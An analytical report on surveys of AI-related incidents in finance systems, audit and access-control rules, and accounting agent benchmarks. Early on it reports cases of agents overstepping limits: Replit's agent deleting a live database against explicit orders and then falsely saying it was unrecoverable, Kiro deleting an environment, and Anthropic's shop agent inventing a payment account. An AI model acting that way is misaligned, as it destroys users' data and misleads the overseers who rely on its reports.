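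Anthropic published the results that June under the title *Project Vend*. The agent sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discounts to employees who talked it into them. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Anthropic wrote that it would not hire the agent to run such a business, but thought better instructions and tools could fix many of the failures.

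A finance department would consider the agent's role a segregation-of-duties conflict, because it handled buying, pricing and payment instructions, and no second party had to approve a sale below cost. The losses were tiny because Anthropic risked only a small sum. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, is also far behind those available in late 2026, so the case is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does now.

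The second case, which had no financial motive, occurred in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose product writes software from plain-language instructions. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

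Lemkin's order was only text in a conversation. The agent still had permission to change the live database, and no other control blocked the command. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the records, but he tried anyway and got them back. Anyone who believed the agent would have given up on recoverable data, which is a good reason to be careful with an AI's explanations of its own actions.

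Lemkin mostly lost time. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered him a refund. Masad said Replit was introducing automatic separation between the database that developers experiment on and the one that real users depend on.

The cause is more contested in a case at Amazon. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, an AI coding agent, had contributed to a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, in December 2025. People who spoke to the newspaper said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region.

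Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. An engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have, and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It published no estimate of the loss and said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

Both accounts can be true, since the excessive permissions made the deletion possible and the agent carried it out. Amazon's version fits Cosgrove's argument about inherited access, because the agent could do whatever the engineer's role allowed. But an engineer with the same role might have looked for a less drastic fix before deleting a live environment. Amazon later required a second person to review access to its live systems.

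## Who oversees the AI, and what auditors find

Of the 879 AI users in Delinea's survey, 11%, or about 97 people, said their governance and security controls were keeping pace with AI deployment. THE Journal's key takeaways describe this as the share with "adequate" controls, but keeping pace is not quite the same as being adequate. A company with good controls may feel they have fallen behind if it doubles its number of agents in a year, and a company with only one small AI tool can truthfully say its controls have kept up even if they are poor.

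The other questions on oversight and audits were about access to business applications in general. THE Journal doesn't say how many respondents those results are based on, but it links the 879 only to the "AI-specific analysis", so the other results are probably shares of all 1,000 respondents.

| What respondents reported | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Controls keep pace with AI deployment | 11% | 879 AI users |
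| They continuously monitor and manage cumulative access risk across applications | 46% | Probably 1,000 |
| Each application has a single named owner, tracked in one system of record | 22% | Probably 1,000 |
| More critical applications fall outside access governance or SOX compliance than two years ago | 60% | Probably 1,000 |
| They are confident that their access controls would withstand an external audit | 95% | Probably 1,000 |
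| Access-related audit findings recurred in consecutive years | 26% | Probably 1,000 |
| Some findings stayed unresolved for three years or more | 25% | Probably 1,000 |

### Owners, permissions and blind spots

Cumulative access risk comes from permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, like the manufacturer's agent's ability to create suppliers in one system and approve payments in another. Monitoring this risk continuously is a demanding standard. A quarterly comparison of the two systems would have caught the conflict before the agent paid the forged invoice. Some of the 54% who did not report continuous monitoring may make periodic comparisons like this, but others probably check each application separately and would miss such a conflict.

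The 22% figure also comes from a strict question. A company with 40 critical applications fails if it has named owners for only 39, or if it has owners for all 40 but lists them in two spreadsheets. Ownership still matters, because when someone notices an agent with odd permissions in the payroll system, a particular person has to decide whether to remove those permissions. If the finance and personnel departments each think the other owns the system, the permissions will probably stay.

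The owner of an application may know little about the agents working in it. Delinea found gaps in companies' central view of where they had deployed agents, what permissions the agents had, who owned them and who had approved their use. THE Journal reports no percentages for these gaps. A purchasing manager may know who built the purchasing agent even if nobody at headquarters could list all the company's agents. In a survey by the consulting firm EY, many respondents were unsure they could detect an unauthorized agent, according to Geller (2026), in *Companies’ AI strategies don’t account for their agentic tools*.

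The 60% figure is harder to interpret. It counts companies where the number of uncovered applications rose, so a rise from two to three counts as much as a rise from two to thirty. It also combines two kinds of coverage, SOX work and access governance. A company can reasonably leave a customer service system out of its SOX work if the system does not affect the accounts. But if the system is outside access governance, nobody regularly reviews who can do what in it. SOX also does not apply to most private companies or most British ones.

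Other surveys suggest that companies write rules for AI faster than they enforce them. Campus Technology reported that in Delinea's September survey of IT and security leaders, 99.7% said their organization had a formal policy on what data AI may access, but only about 51% said their organization checked access against the policy in real time. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers. Over half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% pointed to a gap in approval and control.

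Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off, while Geller reports that nearly three-quarters of firms in EY's survey require a human in the loop for important decisions. Many companies could do both, for example by letting an agent post a $200 invoice by itself but requiring a manager's approval for a $200,000 one.

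### What the law requires

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to report on financial controls every year and, at larger companies, requires the auditor to give an opinion on them. This is separate from the auditor's opinion on the accounts, so the auditor must test the controls even if every number in the accounts is right.

Section 404 does not describe good controls in any detail, so most US public companies use a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body that five accounting and auditing associations sponsor. Journal of Accountancy's *COSO creates audit-ready guidance for governing generative AI* identifies the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, as one of the sponsors. COSO released its guidance on internal controls for generative AI on February 23, 2026, according to Deloitte's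 *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*.

The British rule is newer and lighter. Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, a company's board should review its risk management and internal controls at least once a year. In the annual report, the board must declare whether the company's material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. It must also describe any that were ineffective and what it is doing about them. *Mythbuster* (2026), from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors and company reporting, gives the full wording.

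The rule applies to financial years beginning on or after January 1, 2026. It covers two categories of listed company, commercial companies and closed-ended investment funds, according to Few-Wiegratz (2026), in *UK Corporate Governance Code Provision 29*. The Chartered IIA, the British body for internal auditors, stresses that the approach is "comply or explain", which lets a company depart from the code if it explains why. The regulator said in FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster* that reporting under the provision would begin in 2027. The British finance leaders in Delinea's survey therefore answered before their boards had to make a first declaration.

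The FRC's *Overview of the Corporate Governance Code 2024* compares Provision 29 of the UK code with the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). The Securities and Exchange Commission enforces SOX, which covers controls over financial reporting. Provision 29 also covers material controls outside finance, but shareholders judge what the board reports, and no outside auditor has to attest to it.

British auditors must read the declaration and consider whether it conflicts with the accounts or with anything they learned during the audit. They do not have to test the controls behind it, although they may choose to test some for their own purposes. An auditor who checks a company's payments directly against invoices and bank records may give little attention to the permissions of the agent that made the payments. Some British respondents who said they expected to pass an external audit may therefore have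 had an easier test in mind than American ones did. A British subsidiary of a company listed in the United States may still face SOX testing.

Boards must also decide which controls are material, because the code does not set a single definition. If an agent approves most of a company's supplier payments, the board would find it hard to leave out the controls over the agent's permissions. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether the board included them. Forvis Mazars' *Provision 29* cites the regulator's November 2025 review, which found that only 40% of companies gave meaningful detail on what their control review covered or who conducted it.

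### How an auditor tests access controls

An auditor first decides which applications to examine, usually by starting with the accounts where a large error is possible and working back to the systems that supply their numbers. An AI agent can connect another system to those accounts without anyone telling the auditor. For example, an agent might read complaints in the customer service system to estimate how many customers will not pay. Once the agent posts that estimate to the accounts, an error in the complaints can become an error in reported profit, so the customer service system now matters to the audit.

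The auditor then needs a complete list of the accounts in each application and what each one can do. One standard test compares the active accounts with the personnel department's list of people who have left. This test finds former employees whose logins still work, but it misses an orphaned agent with its own credential, because the agent was never an employee and so isn't on that list.

The auditor next samples permission changes and, for each one, asks to see the request, the approval and the permission that the administrator actually granted. Auditors commonly sample about 25 items for a control that operates every day. If 10% of all the changes were improper, a random sample of 25 would include at least one of them 93% of the time. If only 2% were improper, that would fall to 40%. A clean sample is good evidence against a general breakdown in approvals but weak evidence against occasional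 faults.

An agent with dangerous permissions may be a single item on a long list of permission changes. If the company made 1,200 changes during the year, a sample of 25 has about a 2% chance of including that item. Auditors partly make up for this by checking powerful accounts, such as administrators' accounts, separately. But an agent with ordinary permissions in four different systems might not stand out in any of them.

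Auditors also sample changes to the software to check whether someone tested and approved each one. This lets them do less testing of ordinary automated controls. If a program blocks every payment above $10,000 that lacks a second approval, and nobody has changed the program, the auditor may need to test the block only once.

That shortcut is much harder to justify for an AI agent, whose output can change with its instructions or the model version. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends treating an AI system's instructions and data connections as controlled settings, with a version history and documented approval for each change. It also recommends that the people who can configure the AI not approve its output. An auditor who follows this advice would sample changes to an agent's instructions as well as its permissions.

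After a company fixes a faulty control, the auditor tests it again, but the control first has to run long enough to show whether it works. A quarterly access review repaired in November may run only once before the year ends on December 31, so a finding can carry over into a second year even if the company responded promptly.

Removing an agent's permission takes only a few minutes, but the agent may then get stuck halfway through its work. If that happens in the last week of the quarter, an administrator may restore the permission and plan to resolve the conflict later, and the auditor will find it again the following year.

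### When a person's approval counts as evidence

COSO's guidance is most useful in explaining what a human reviewer adds. It identifies when management is relying on AI output as evidence that a financial control works. Suppose an AI matches accounting entries to their supporting documents. The company is relying on the AI if a manager approves the entries after looking only at the AI's results, but not if an employee repeats the matching for all or a sample of the entries and documents the review.

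A company that relies on the AI needs stronger evidence. COSO lists a clear reason for the choice of sample, an account of how the company resolved exceptions, and a record of the instructions, settings and model version. The company must also keep enough evidence to show how the control was designed and that it worked.

Under this test, a company whose second approver sees only the agent's own records must still prove that the agent works. This is the right result, because such an approver would have stopped few of the manufacturer's forged invoices.

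COSO also wants every generative AI tool to have a named owner with the authority to change it, which is similar to what Delinea asked about applications. Unlike Delinea, COSO doesn't sell access governance software, although one of the guidance's five authors works for EY, which audits and advises companies.

COSO also suggests that the definition of a "control failure" may need to change for AI, with companies setting acceptable ranges for accuracy and other measures instead of a simple pass or fail. This makes sense for an agent that reads invoices, since clerks misread some too. It makes less sense for permissions, because whether an agent can both create a supplier and pay it is a yes-or-no question.

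The guidance has no legal force, but the accounting firm EisnerAmper expects external auditors to refer to it increasingly when they evaluate AI controls. The British regulator has focused more on the auditors themselves. Its June 2025 guidance on AI covers audit firms' own use of the technology, and its 2026 explanation of auditors' duties under Provision 29 does not mention AI.

Chard (2026), in *Why your AP AI will fail an audit*, predicts that most of the finance agents coming to market in 2026 will not survive closer attention to governance. But *AI governance tests financial controls* (Wilson, 2026) quotes Steve Soter of Workiva, which sells financial reporting software, as seeing "a different flavor of the same risk". Soter, a former controller, would ask where the data came from, who touched it, what happened to it, and how someone reviewed and approved it. The two views are compatible,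 because an agent that leaves no record of these things would fail a review based on Soter's old questions as well as one based on new ones.

### When a fault becomes a material weakness

Auditors of US public companies sort faults in financial controls into three grades. The mildest is a deficiency. A significant deficiency is serious enough to deserve attention from the people who oversee the company's financial reporting. A material weakness is a fault, or a combination of faults, that creates a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or catch a material error in its accounts in time. An error is material if it is large enough to matter to investors.

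A fault can be a material weakness even if it has not caused an error. If a company has even one material weakness, management cannot call its controls effective, and the auditor must give an adverse opinion on them. The auditor can still approve the accounts if further testing shows that the numbers are right. If all the faults are less serious, the company can get a clean opinion on both its controls and its accounts.

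The grade an auditor gives a fault depends heavily on how much money is exposed to it. Suppose a company earns $20 million a year before tax, and its auditor treats errors above $1 million as material. A clerk in one small office can both create suppliers and approve payments, but the office spends only $300,000 a year. The auditor records a deficiency, because even if every payment were false, the total would be well below $1 million.

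The company then gives an agent the same role for all its offices, which together spend $40 million a year. This is the same conflict the auditor recorded before, but errors in 2.5% of the spending would now total $1 million. A finding that was minor for years could therefore become a material weakness.

Other checks may keep the grade down. COSO describes an accounting team whose AI estimated monthly expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the AI failed to record the expense for the months in between. The team caught the omission in its month-end comparison of expected and actual figures, but the books closed late and needed an adjustment the following month. An auditor would take that comparison into account because it stopped the error from lasting.

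According to Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), a significant deficiency in the same area as a material control does not necessarily contradict a board's declaration that its material controls are effective. The auditor has to judge whether the two are consistent.

### Confidence alongside recurring findings

Delinea said in its press release that the research "compares audit confidence with access control outcomes". The comparison is between the 95% who expected their access controls to withstand an external audit and the roughly one in four with recurring or long-unresolved findings.

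The two groups must overlap. If both percentages have the same base, only 5% of respondents lacked confidence. Even if all of them had recurring findings, that would leave

26% − 5% = 21%

who were confident and had recurring findings. This is at least 210 people if the base is 1,000, and they make up at least four-fifths of everyone with recurring findings. The same calculation gives at least 20% for those with findings unresolved for three years or more. Rounding could lower either figure by about a point.

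How the 26% and the 25% relate is less clear. A finding that stays open for three years would normally appear in consecutive audits, so most of the 25% should also be among the 26%. But then nearly every company with a recurring finding would have had one that was at least three years old, which seems odd because many should have lasted only two years. Some respondents may have counted a finding as recurring only if it came back after the company had fixed it. The two groups could then be largely separate, and up to 51% of respondents could have had one problem or the other.

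Whether the respondents' confidence contradicts the findings depends on how they understood "withstand scrutiny". If they took it to mean receiving a clean opinion, a finance chief who has received one three years running, despite the same minor finding each time, has good reason to expect another. If they took it to mean that the auditor will find nothing wrong, the audit histories of at least 21% make their answers doubtful. The first meaning seems more likely, since the auditor's opinion is the result that finance chiefs have to report to the board. Some of the findings may also have come from internal auditors, who often examine areas that the external auditor does not.

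So the contrast is weaker evidence of complacency than Delinea implies. The old findings are still a bad sign, because these companies knew about a fault and didn't fix it.

A larger mismatch in Delinea's figures is that at least 83% of the AI users expected to pass an external audit but did not say that their controls were keeping pace with AI. About 782 of the 879 AI users did not say that their controls were keeping pace. If 95% of all 1,000 respondents were confident about an audit, only 50 were not, which leaves at least 732 AI users in both groups. If the 95% refers to AI users alone, the minimum is 84%.

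These answers can also be consistent, because an audit covers a completed year. A finance leader answering in 2026 would mostly have been thinking of audits of 2025 or earlier, when the company may have had no agents to audit. Past success in audits is a good guide to how auditors will judge employees' access, but a much poorer guide to how they will judge agents they have never tested.

*74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports on another survey, which did try to compare confidence with readiness for AI in particular. Only 27% of enterprises were actually audit-ready, so at least 47% were overconfident by the survey's standard, though this result depends heavily on what it counted as ready.

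## Does giving AI more control lead to more incidents?

The articles in THE Journal and Campus Technology both open by describing trouble companies have had "as they give artificial intelligence more control" of important software. The 84% comes later in the same sentence, and most readers will probably conclude that the extra control caused the problems, although "as" might literally mean only that the two things happened in the same period.

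The sentence credits Delinea with the research, but the causal hint seems to be the reporter's. Delinea's headline gives the share of AI-using organizations that had an issue, and the line below it mentions inconsistent oversight of agents. Delinea doesn't attribute the issues to greater control in either place. Its January prediction of more incidents comes closer, but it was about excessive permissions rather than control. An agent whose job is to pay suppliers has a lot of control, but it may have only the permissions the job requires.

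Companies are giving AI more control, but it is much less clear that this causes more incidents. Lagonsin reports that 70% of organizations in Illumio's survey let AI make decisions that required human approval a year ago. Pathlock, which sells access governance software, found that 28% let agents approve transactions.

### What the survey's own numbers allow

The two articles give the 35% with agents as a share of "surveyed organizations" and, in the next sentence, the 11% as a share of organizations using AI. This suggests the 35% refers to all 1,000 respondents. If so, about 350 companies had agents and 529 used AI without them.

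At least 388 of the 738 companies with an issue therefore had no agents, and the same numbers limit how far apart the two groups can be:

| Assumption | Companies with agents that reported an issue (of 350) | AI users without agents that reported an issue (of 529) |
|---|---|---|
| As many issues as possible at companies with agents | 350 (100%) | 388 (73%) |
| The same rate in both groups | 294 (84%) | 444 (84%) |
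| As few issues as possible at companies with agents | 209 (60%) | 529 (100%) |

So companies with agents were at most 1.36 times as likely to report an issue as other AI users, and may have been less likely. If the 35% is a share of the 879 AI users instead, the maximum ratio is 1.33.

If the companies with agents in the first row had had the same 73% rate as the others, they would have had about 257 cases instead of 350. Agents would then account for the difference, about 93 of the 738 cases, or one in eight. Their share could be higher only if the companies that adopted agents were otherwise more careful than the rest.

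Neither article explains whether a company piloting an agent on a few invoices counted as having deployed one. At least 388 of the 738 companies with an issue had no agents by Delinea's count, which is only 19 more than half. If Delinea left 20 companies with pilots out of the 35%, it would no longer be certain that most of the companies with an issue had no agents. It would still be likely, unless there were many more pilots than that.

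A bigger limitation is that the survey counts each company once, however many problems it had. Its numbers rule out agents as the main reason so many companies reported a problem, but agents could still be making problems much more frequent or more expensive without changing the 84%.

### What a fair comparison would need

Neither article reports separate issue rates for companies with and without agents. Delinea could replace the range in the table with these two percentages, because the same people answered both questions. Even in a random sample of this size, chance alone could explain a difference of less than about five percentage points between the two rates.

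A larger difference could still be misleading, because big companies are probably more likely to have agents and also have more transactions and applications in which something can go wrong. In the following invented example, agents have no effect. With or without them, 95% of large companies and 73% of smaller ones report an issue.

| | With agents | Without agents |
|---|---|---|
| 440 large companies | 264 companies, 95% with an issue | 176 companies, 95% with an issue |
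| 439 smaller companies | 88 companies, 73% with an issue | 351 companies, 73% with an issue |
| All 879 | 352 companies, 89.5% with an issue | 527 companies, 80.3% with an issue |

The bottom row has a nine-point gap even though the agents in this example do no harm. The gap exists entirely because three quarters of the companies with agents are large. Comparing companies of similar size removes this distortion, and an analyst should also compare companies with similar numbers of applications.

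The survey also may not show whether a company had agents when its issues occurred. Respondents reported issues from the past year, but they apparently reported the agents they had when they answered. A company that started using its first agent in August may have had its only issue in March. Another company may have withdrawn an agent after a bad experience and then answered that it had none.

A stronger study would count errors per 10,000 transactions at each company before and after it let an agent post entries without approval, and compare the change with that at companies that had not yet done so. This would also show whether the agents were more or less accurate than the process they replaced.

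The 121 respondents whose organizations don't use AI in these applications could serve as a comparison group for this last point. Those organizations can't have had an AI-related issue, but they can have had an incorrect transaction or a segregation-of-duties conflict. If Delinea had asked all respondents about such problems, whatever the cause, and 80% of those without AI had also reported one, the 84% would look rather ordinary. With 121 respondents, the margin of error is up to nine points, which is still small enough to reveal a big difference.

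### Other reasons the two might rise together

Incidents can increase along with AI's control because companies use AI for more work. A company whose AI handles 5,000 invoices a year and gets one in 5,000 wrong has about a 63% chance of at least one error during the year. If the company buys a system that makes half as many mistakes per invoice, and trusts it enough to give it 20,000 invoices a year, that chance rises to about 86%. A survey like Delinea's would then be more likely to count the company as having had an incident after the improvement than before it.

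Closer monitoring can have the same effect. Suppose two companies each have 10 AI errors in a year. One has a 5% chance of noticing each error. The other, which began logging everything when it gave its agent permission to make payments, has a 30% chance. The first company has a 40% chance of finding at least one error, and the second has a 97% chance. If companies tend to watch their AI more closely when they give it more control, control will appear to cause more errors even when the number of errors is the same. Agents can also make errors harder to notice, for example when they work overnight through a shared account, so the bias can also run the other way.

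Some of the access problems also predate the agents. A quarter of Delinea's respondents had audit findings that had been unresolved for at least three years, so those findings must date from 2023 or earlier, when hardly any finance department had an AI agent. When an agent inherits an old permission conflict, a respondent can truthfully report the conflict as an AI-related issue.

This third explanation applies to permission conflicts but not to a misread invoice or an untraceable AI action. It also doesn't rule out the agent as a contributing cause, because an old conflict may become more dangerous when it passes from a clerk who handled fifty invoices to an agent that handles thousands.

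### A survey that did compare companies

Teleport (2026), which sells identity and access controls for computer infrastructure, interviewed 205 security chiefs, security architects and platform leaders. Digitalisation World's *AI holds more privileged access than human counterparts* reports that 76% of organizations whose AI had more access than it needed had incidents, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to the access it needed. Teleport rounds the ratio to 4.5. The coverage of Delinea's survey doesn't include this kind of comparison.

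A gap of 59 points is too large to be chance, even if only 30 of the organizations enforced least privilege. But Teleport also says in its headline that over-privileged AI systems "drive" the higher rate, which a single survey can't establish. Companies that enforce least privilege are probably careful in other ways too. Respondents may also have judged their permissions with hindsight. After an incident, a security chief investigates and often finds that the AI had more access than it needed, while a company without an incident may never have looked.

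Teleport also reported in its *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) that 72% of organizations that were confident in their AI deployments had an incident, compared with 33% of those that were not. The confident organizations may have granted AI broader permissions, but they may also have used it more, which would raise the incident rate without any excess access. Access may therefore not be the "one variable that explains everything", as Teleport describes it.

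The results may not carry over to accounting systems either, because Teleport polled US infrastructure security leaders about AI in uses such as incident detection and compliance automation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*. The poll is still better evidence that access matters than the 84% figure is, because it compares companies that gave their AI different amounts of access. It supports Delinea's January warning about excessive permissions more than the reporter's broader claim about control.

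### How well agents do accounting work

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by giving agents tasks with known answers. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) does this with 10 simulated companies, each with its books frozen at the end of a month. Mercor, a company that sells expert-made data for training AI, built the test with another company, Ramp. Experts with a median of 11 years' experience wrote the 160 tasks, which include matching two sets of records, posting bills, explaining differences from the budget and estimating costs not yet recorded.

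The agent receives a short request like one a manager might give an accountant, without instructions on how to do the work. It has to find the files it needs, 7.5 on average, and produce an answer. Another AI model then grades the answer against about 14 yes-or-no criteria. This grader agreed with human experts on 97% of criteria.

Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine models in the July paper, met 56.4% of the criteria. Each model tried each task eight times, but none got more than 21.5% of the tasks entirely right on at least one try, or more than 2.6% on all eight.

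The mistakes were mostly errors of judgment. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models and found no failures in using the software. In one task, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written authorization and released $15,000 in restricted funds. Limiting an agent to the permissions it needs, known as least privilege, would not prevent that mistake.

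In another task, a law firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 in contract attorneys' fees as its own expense instead of as an advance on behalf of a client. Muse Spark 1.1 compared the two records of client advances and concluded that they matched because both showed a balance of zero, but the $23,500 was missing from both. The model had found the attorneys' bills but never opened the document that authorized the firm to recover the cost.

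The researchers chose the tasks partly because three earlier models had done badly on them, and they left out any task that required a person's involvement, so these scores don't measure error rates in everyday bookkeeping. A real accountant who isn't sure whether a donor has approved something can ask. Mercor also has a commercial reason to show that models still need training.

Newer models do considerably better. By late November 2026, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* listed a top score of 71.5%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* attributes that score to Gemini 4 Argon and lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%. Mercor had cut the test from 160 tasks to 100, so the change in tasks could explain some of the improvement. Mercor still reports that the best models fully complete "only a small share of tasks on the first try".

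A second test comes closer to what Delinea asked about, because its agents change records in a working business system. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) introduced ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in the ERP system Odoo. An agent might have to fill several customers' orders on time and at the lowest cost by using stock, buying from suppliers or scheduling production. A program calculates the best possible result in advance, then checks the records the agent leaves.

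Agents followed every rule in 25.9% of attempts, and in 17.4% they also reached the best result. These averages include some weak models and agents that had to work by clicking on a screen. Agents that could write code and connect to Odoo directly did better, solving 70.5% of the easy tasks at least once in five tries and 22.3% of the hard ones. The strongest models in the test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the newest.

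When the agents failed, they usually broke a stated rule. Those that followed all the rules came close to the best result, averaging 93.4 out of 100 for the quality of their decisions. This is a problem for a finance department, which can tolerate a slightly expensive order more easily than one that breaks purchasing policy. The agents had to look for some of the rules in notes attached to supplier or customer records, where real companies also keep many rules.

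In a third test, τ³-Banking, agents handle customer support for a financial technology company, including disputes and account changes, and have to follow about 700 connected policy documents. Mercor lists Kimi K3.1 Pro first, with 59.8% on 97 tasks. The margin of error is about eight points, so this is not clearly better than Claude Fable 5.2's 55.7%. Both models are recent, so agents still have difficulty following long sets of company rules.

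More access can also make an AI more accurate. *FORCE-Bench* (2026) compares general-purpose AI systems with a finance agent that can look up answers in Dynamics 365 Finance. The finance agent was more accurate than GPT-5.5, which scored 0.67, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.56, because it could read customer balances and payment status directly from the company's records. This benefit comes from permission to read records, which a company can grant without letting the agent change them.

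### How errors build up over a long task

Agents do much worse on long tasks partly because each step is another chance to make an error. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors on different steps are independent, it finishes *n* steps without an error with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% reliability per step, it has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of finishing a 50-step task without an error.

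| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Small improvements in reliability therefore matter a lot. An agent that makes one error in 1,000 steps instead of one in 100 will finish 50 steps without an error 95% of the time.

The formula assumes that nobody corrects errors. If the agent or a colleague fixes four out of five errors as they occur, each step's effective reliability rises from 99% to 99.8%, and the 50-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. Accounting has many such checks. The software rejects an entry whose two sides don't balance, and a comparison with the bank statement reveals a payment that never went out, but neither check catches a balanced entry in the wrong account.

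Errors are also not independent in practice. In *APEX-Accounting*, nine models each attempted every task eight times, and all 72 attempts failed on 58% of the tasks. If every attempt had even a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, only about 2.5% of tasks would have gone unsolved. So the failures were concentrated in tasks the models could not do. An agent that misunderstands a lease in January will therefore probably misunderstand it again in February. Running the agent again won't help much, but once someone has found the mistake, they know where to look for the others.

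Giving AI more control could plausibly contribute to incidents in a way the survey could not detect. When an agent posts an invoice, schedules the payment and updates the cash forecast, one misread amount affects all three before anyone sees it. The agent may make no more mistakes per step than an AI that only writes drafts, but each mistake affects more steps.

### Accountants who work with AI

The tests leave an agent to work alone, which is not how most accountants use AI. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) uses records from a partner firm whose customers use AI in their accounting. AI use was associated with a monthly close 7.5 days faster and 12% more detail in the general ledger, the company's main record of its accounts. Choi and Xie interpret both as signs of better financial reporting. CFO Dive, a news site for finance chiefs, reports that accountants using AI also logged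 more billable hours.

The study therefore points in the opposite direction from the reporter's claim about Delinea's survey, but it doesn't show that AI reduces errors. A company can close its books faster and still make errors, and a more detailed ledger has more accounts where an entry could be misplaced. The accounting firms also chose whether to use AI, and better-organized firms may have adopted it first.

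Choi and Xie registered a plan for an experiment to deal with that last problem. They would recruit about 300 accountants to sort transactions and match accounts, some with AI assistance and some without. Because the researchers decide who gets the AI, a difference in errors between the groups can't come from better firms choosing to use it. A similar experiment could also vary how much the AI does before a person sees the result, which would test the effect of control directly.

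According to Stanford's business school, senior accountants in the study tended to step in when the AI's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when the system had marked it as uncertain. So if a company requires a person to approve every entry, but that person is a junior clerk who rarely objects, the AI in effect posts its own entries. Delinea's survey would not count that company among the 35% with agents.

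## How the figure compares with other counts of AI incidents

Security companies published many such percentages in 2026, and Delinea's 84% is near the top of the range. Delinea's own September survey produced a higher figure, 87%, for AI that had accessed more sensitive data than its task required. Kiteworks, which sells software for exchanging sensitive data, reported in its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) that 80% of organizations had a security or AI-related incident. DigiCert, which sells digital certificates that prove the identity of websites, devices and programs, gave 78% for incidents or vulnerabilities in its *AI Trust Outlook* (2026). Illumio's figure was 76% and Okta's was 58%.

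*Agents Without Guardrails* (Dasher, 2026) reports that AI agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of enterprises. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates ran the survey for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents.

Finance professionals gave by far the lowest figure. In Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), 26% of executives said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company.

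| Sponsor and date | Respondents | Base | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinea, published September 2026 | 2,254 IT and security leaders in eight countries | Organizations using or piloting AI | AI accessed sensitive information beyond its task, "experienced or suspected" | 87% |
| Delinea, published October 2026 | 879 finance and finance technology leaders in the US and UK | Organizations using AI in critical business applications | At least one "AI-related issue" | 84% |
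| Kiteworks, surveyed April to June 2026 | 459 security, compliance and technology professionals | All respondents, with or without AI | At least one general security incident or AI-specific incident | 80% |
| DigiCert, surveyed May 2026 | 1,001 IT and security decision-makers in the US, UK and Australia | All respondents | AI-related security incidents or "AI-related vulnerabilities" | 78% |
| Illumio, published October 2026 | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets | All respondents | At least one AI-related security issue or warning sign | 76% |
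| Cequence Security (EMA), published August 2026 | 202 IT and security leaders | Organizations deploying or evaluating agents | An agent acted outside its intended scope or authorized access | 65% |
| Okta, surveyed March 2026 | 292 executives in seven countries | All executives surveyed | "AI-related security issues or close calls" | 58% |
| Workiva, published August 2026 | Executives, in a survey of 2,272 professionals | Probably the 847 top executives | Internal audits detected AI errors that reached outsiders or the board | 26% |

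Each survey asked a different question. Delinea, Kiteworks, Illumio and Okta asked about the past year, while DigiCert, Cequence and Workiva mention no time limit with their figures, so their respondents may have included older events.

### Close calls, warning signs and weaknesses

EMA's survey shows most clearly how much near misses can add to a total. According to TechInformed, 29% of respondents reported measurable impact on their organization, and 36% reported a near miss that someone caught before it had any material effect. Just over a third knew of neither, and 1% were unsure. The first two groups together make up 65% of respondents. Without near misses, the total would be 29%, or about 59 of the 202 organizations.

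Even that 29% covers very different events. The answer option listed data exposure and financial, operational or reputational consequences as examples, and EMA did not break the answers down by type or severity.

DigiCert's figure also includes weaknesses that may never have caused harm. Suppose a security team tests a new chatbot, finds that outsiders could make it reveal customer addresses, and fixes the fault before launch. The 78% includes that company as well as one that lost the addresses. DigiCert nevertheless presents the figure under the heading "AI security incidents are already here."

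Okta asked about "issues or close calls" but changed the first word in its summary, which describes a "security incident or a close call".

Illumio published percentages for some of the answers behind its total, but the coverage of Delinea's October survey does not include such a breakdown. Lagonsin reports that 35% of Illumio's respondents had received advice from AI that would have been a security risk to follow. At 26% of organizations, AI had connected to systems that the security team had not cleared it to use. In addition, 24% reported unauthorized actions by AI, and the same share reported access to data that should have been off limits.

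None of these four is anywhere near 76%. If they were independent of each other, the share of companies with at least one would be

1 − (0.65 × 0.74 × 0.76 × 0.76) = 72%.

Most of Illumio's total could therefore come from adding together four fairly uncommon problems. The most common, bad advice from a chatbot, is also the mildest, because an employee who reads the advice and ignores it has had no incident in the usual sense. Without that problem, the same calculation gives 57%, almost the same as Okta's figure.

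Delinea's 84% could easily have a similar composition, since it includes permission conflicts and orphaned agents.

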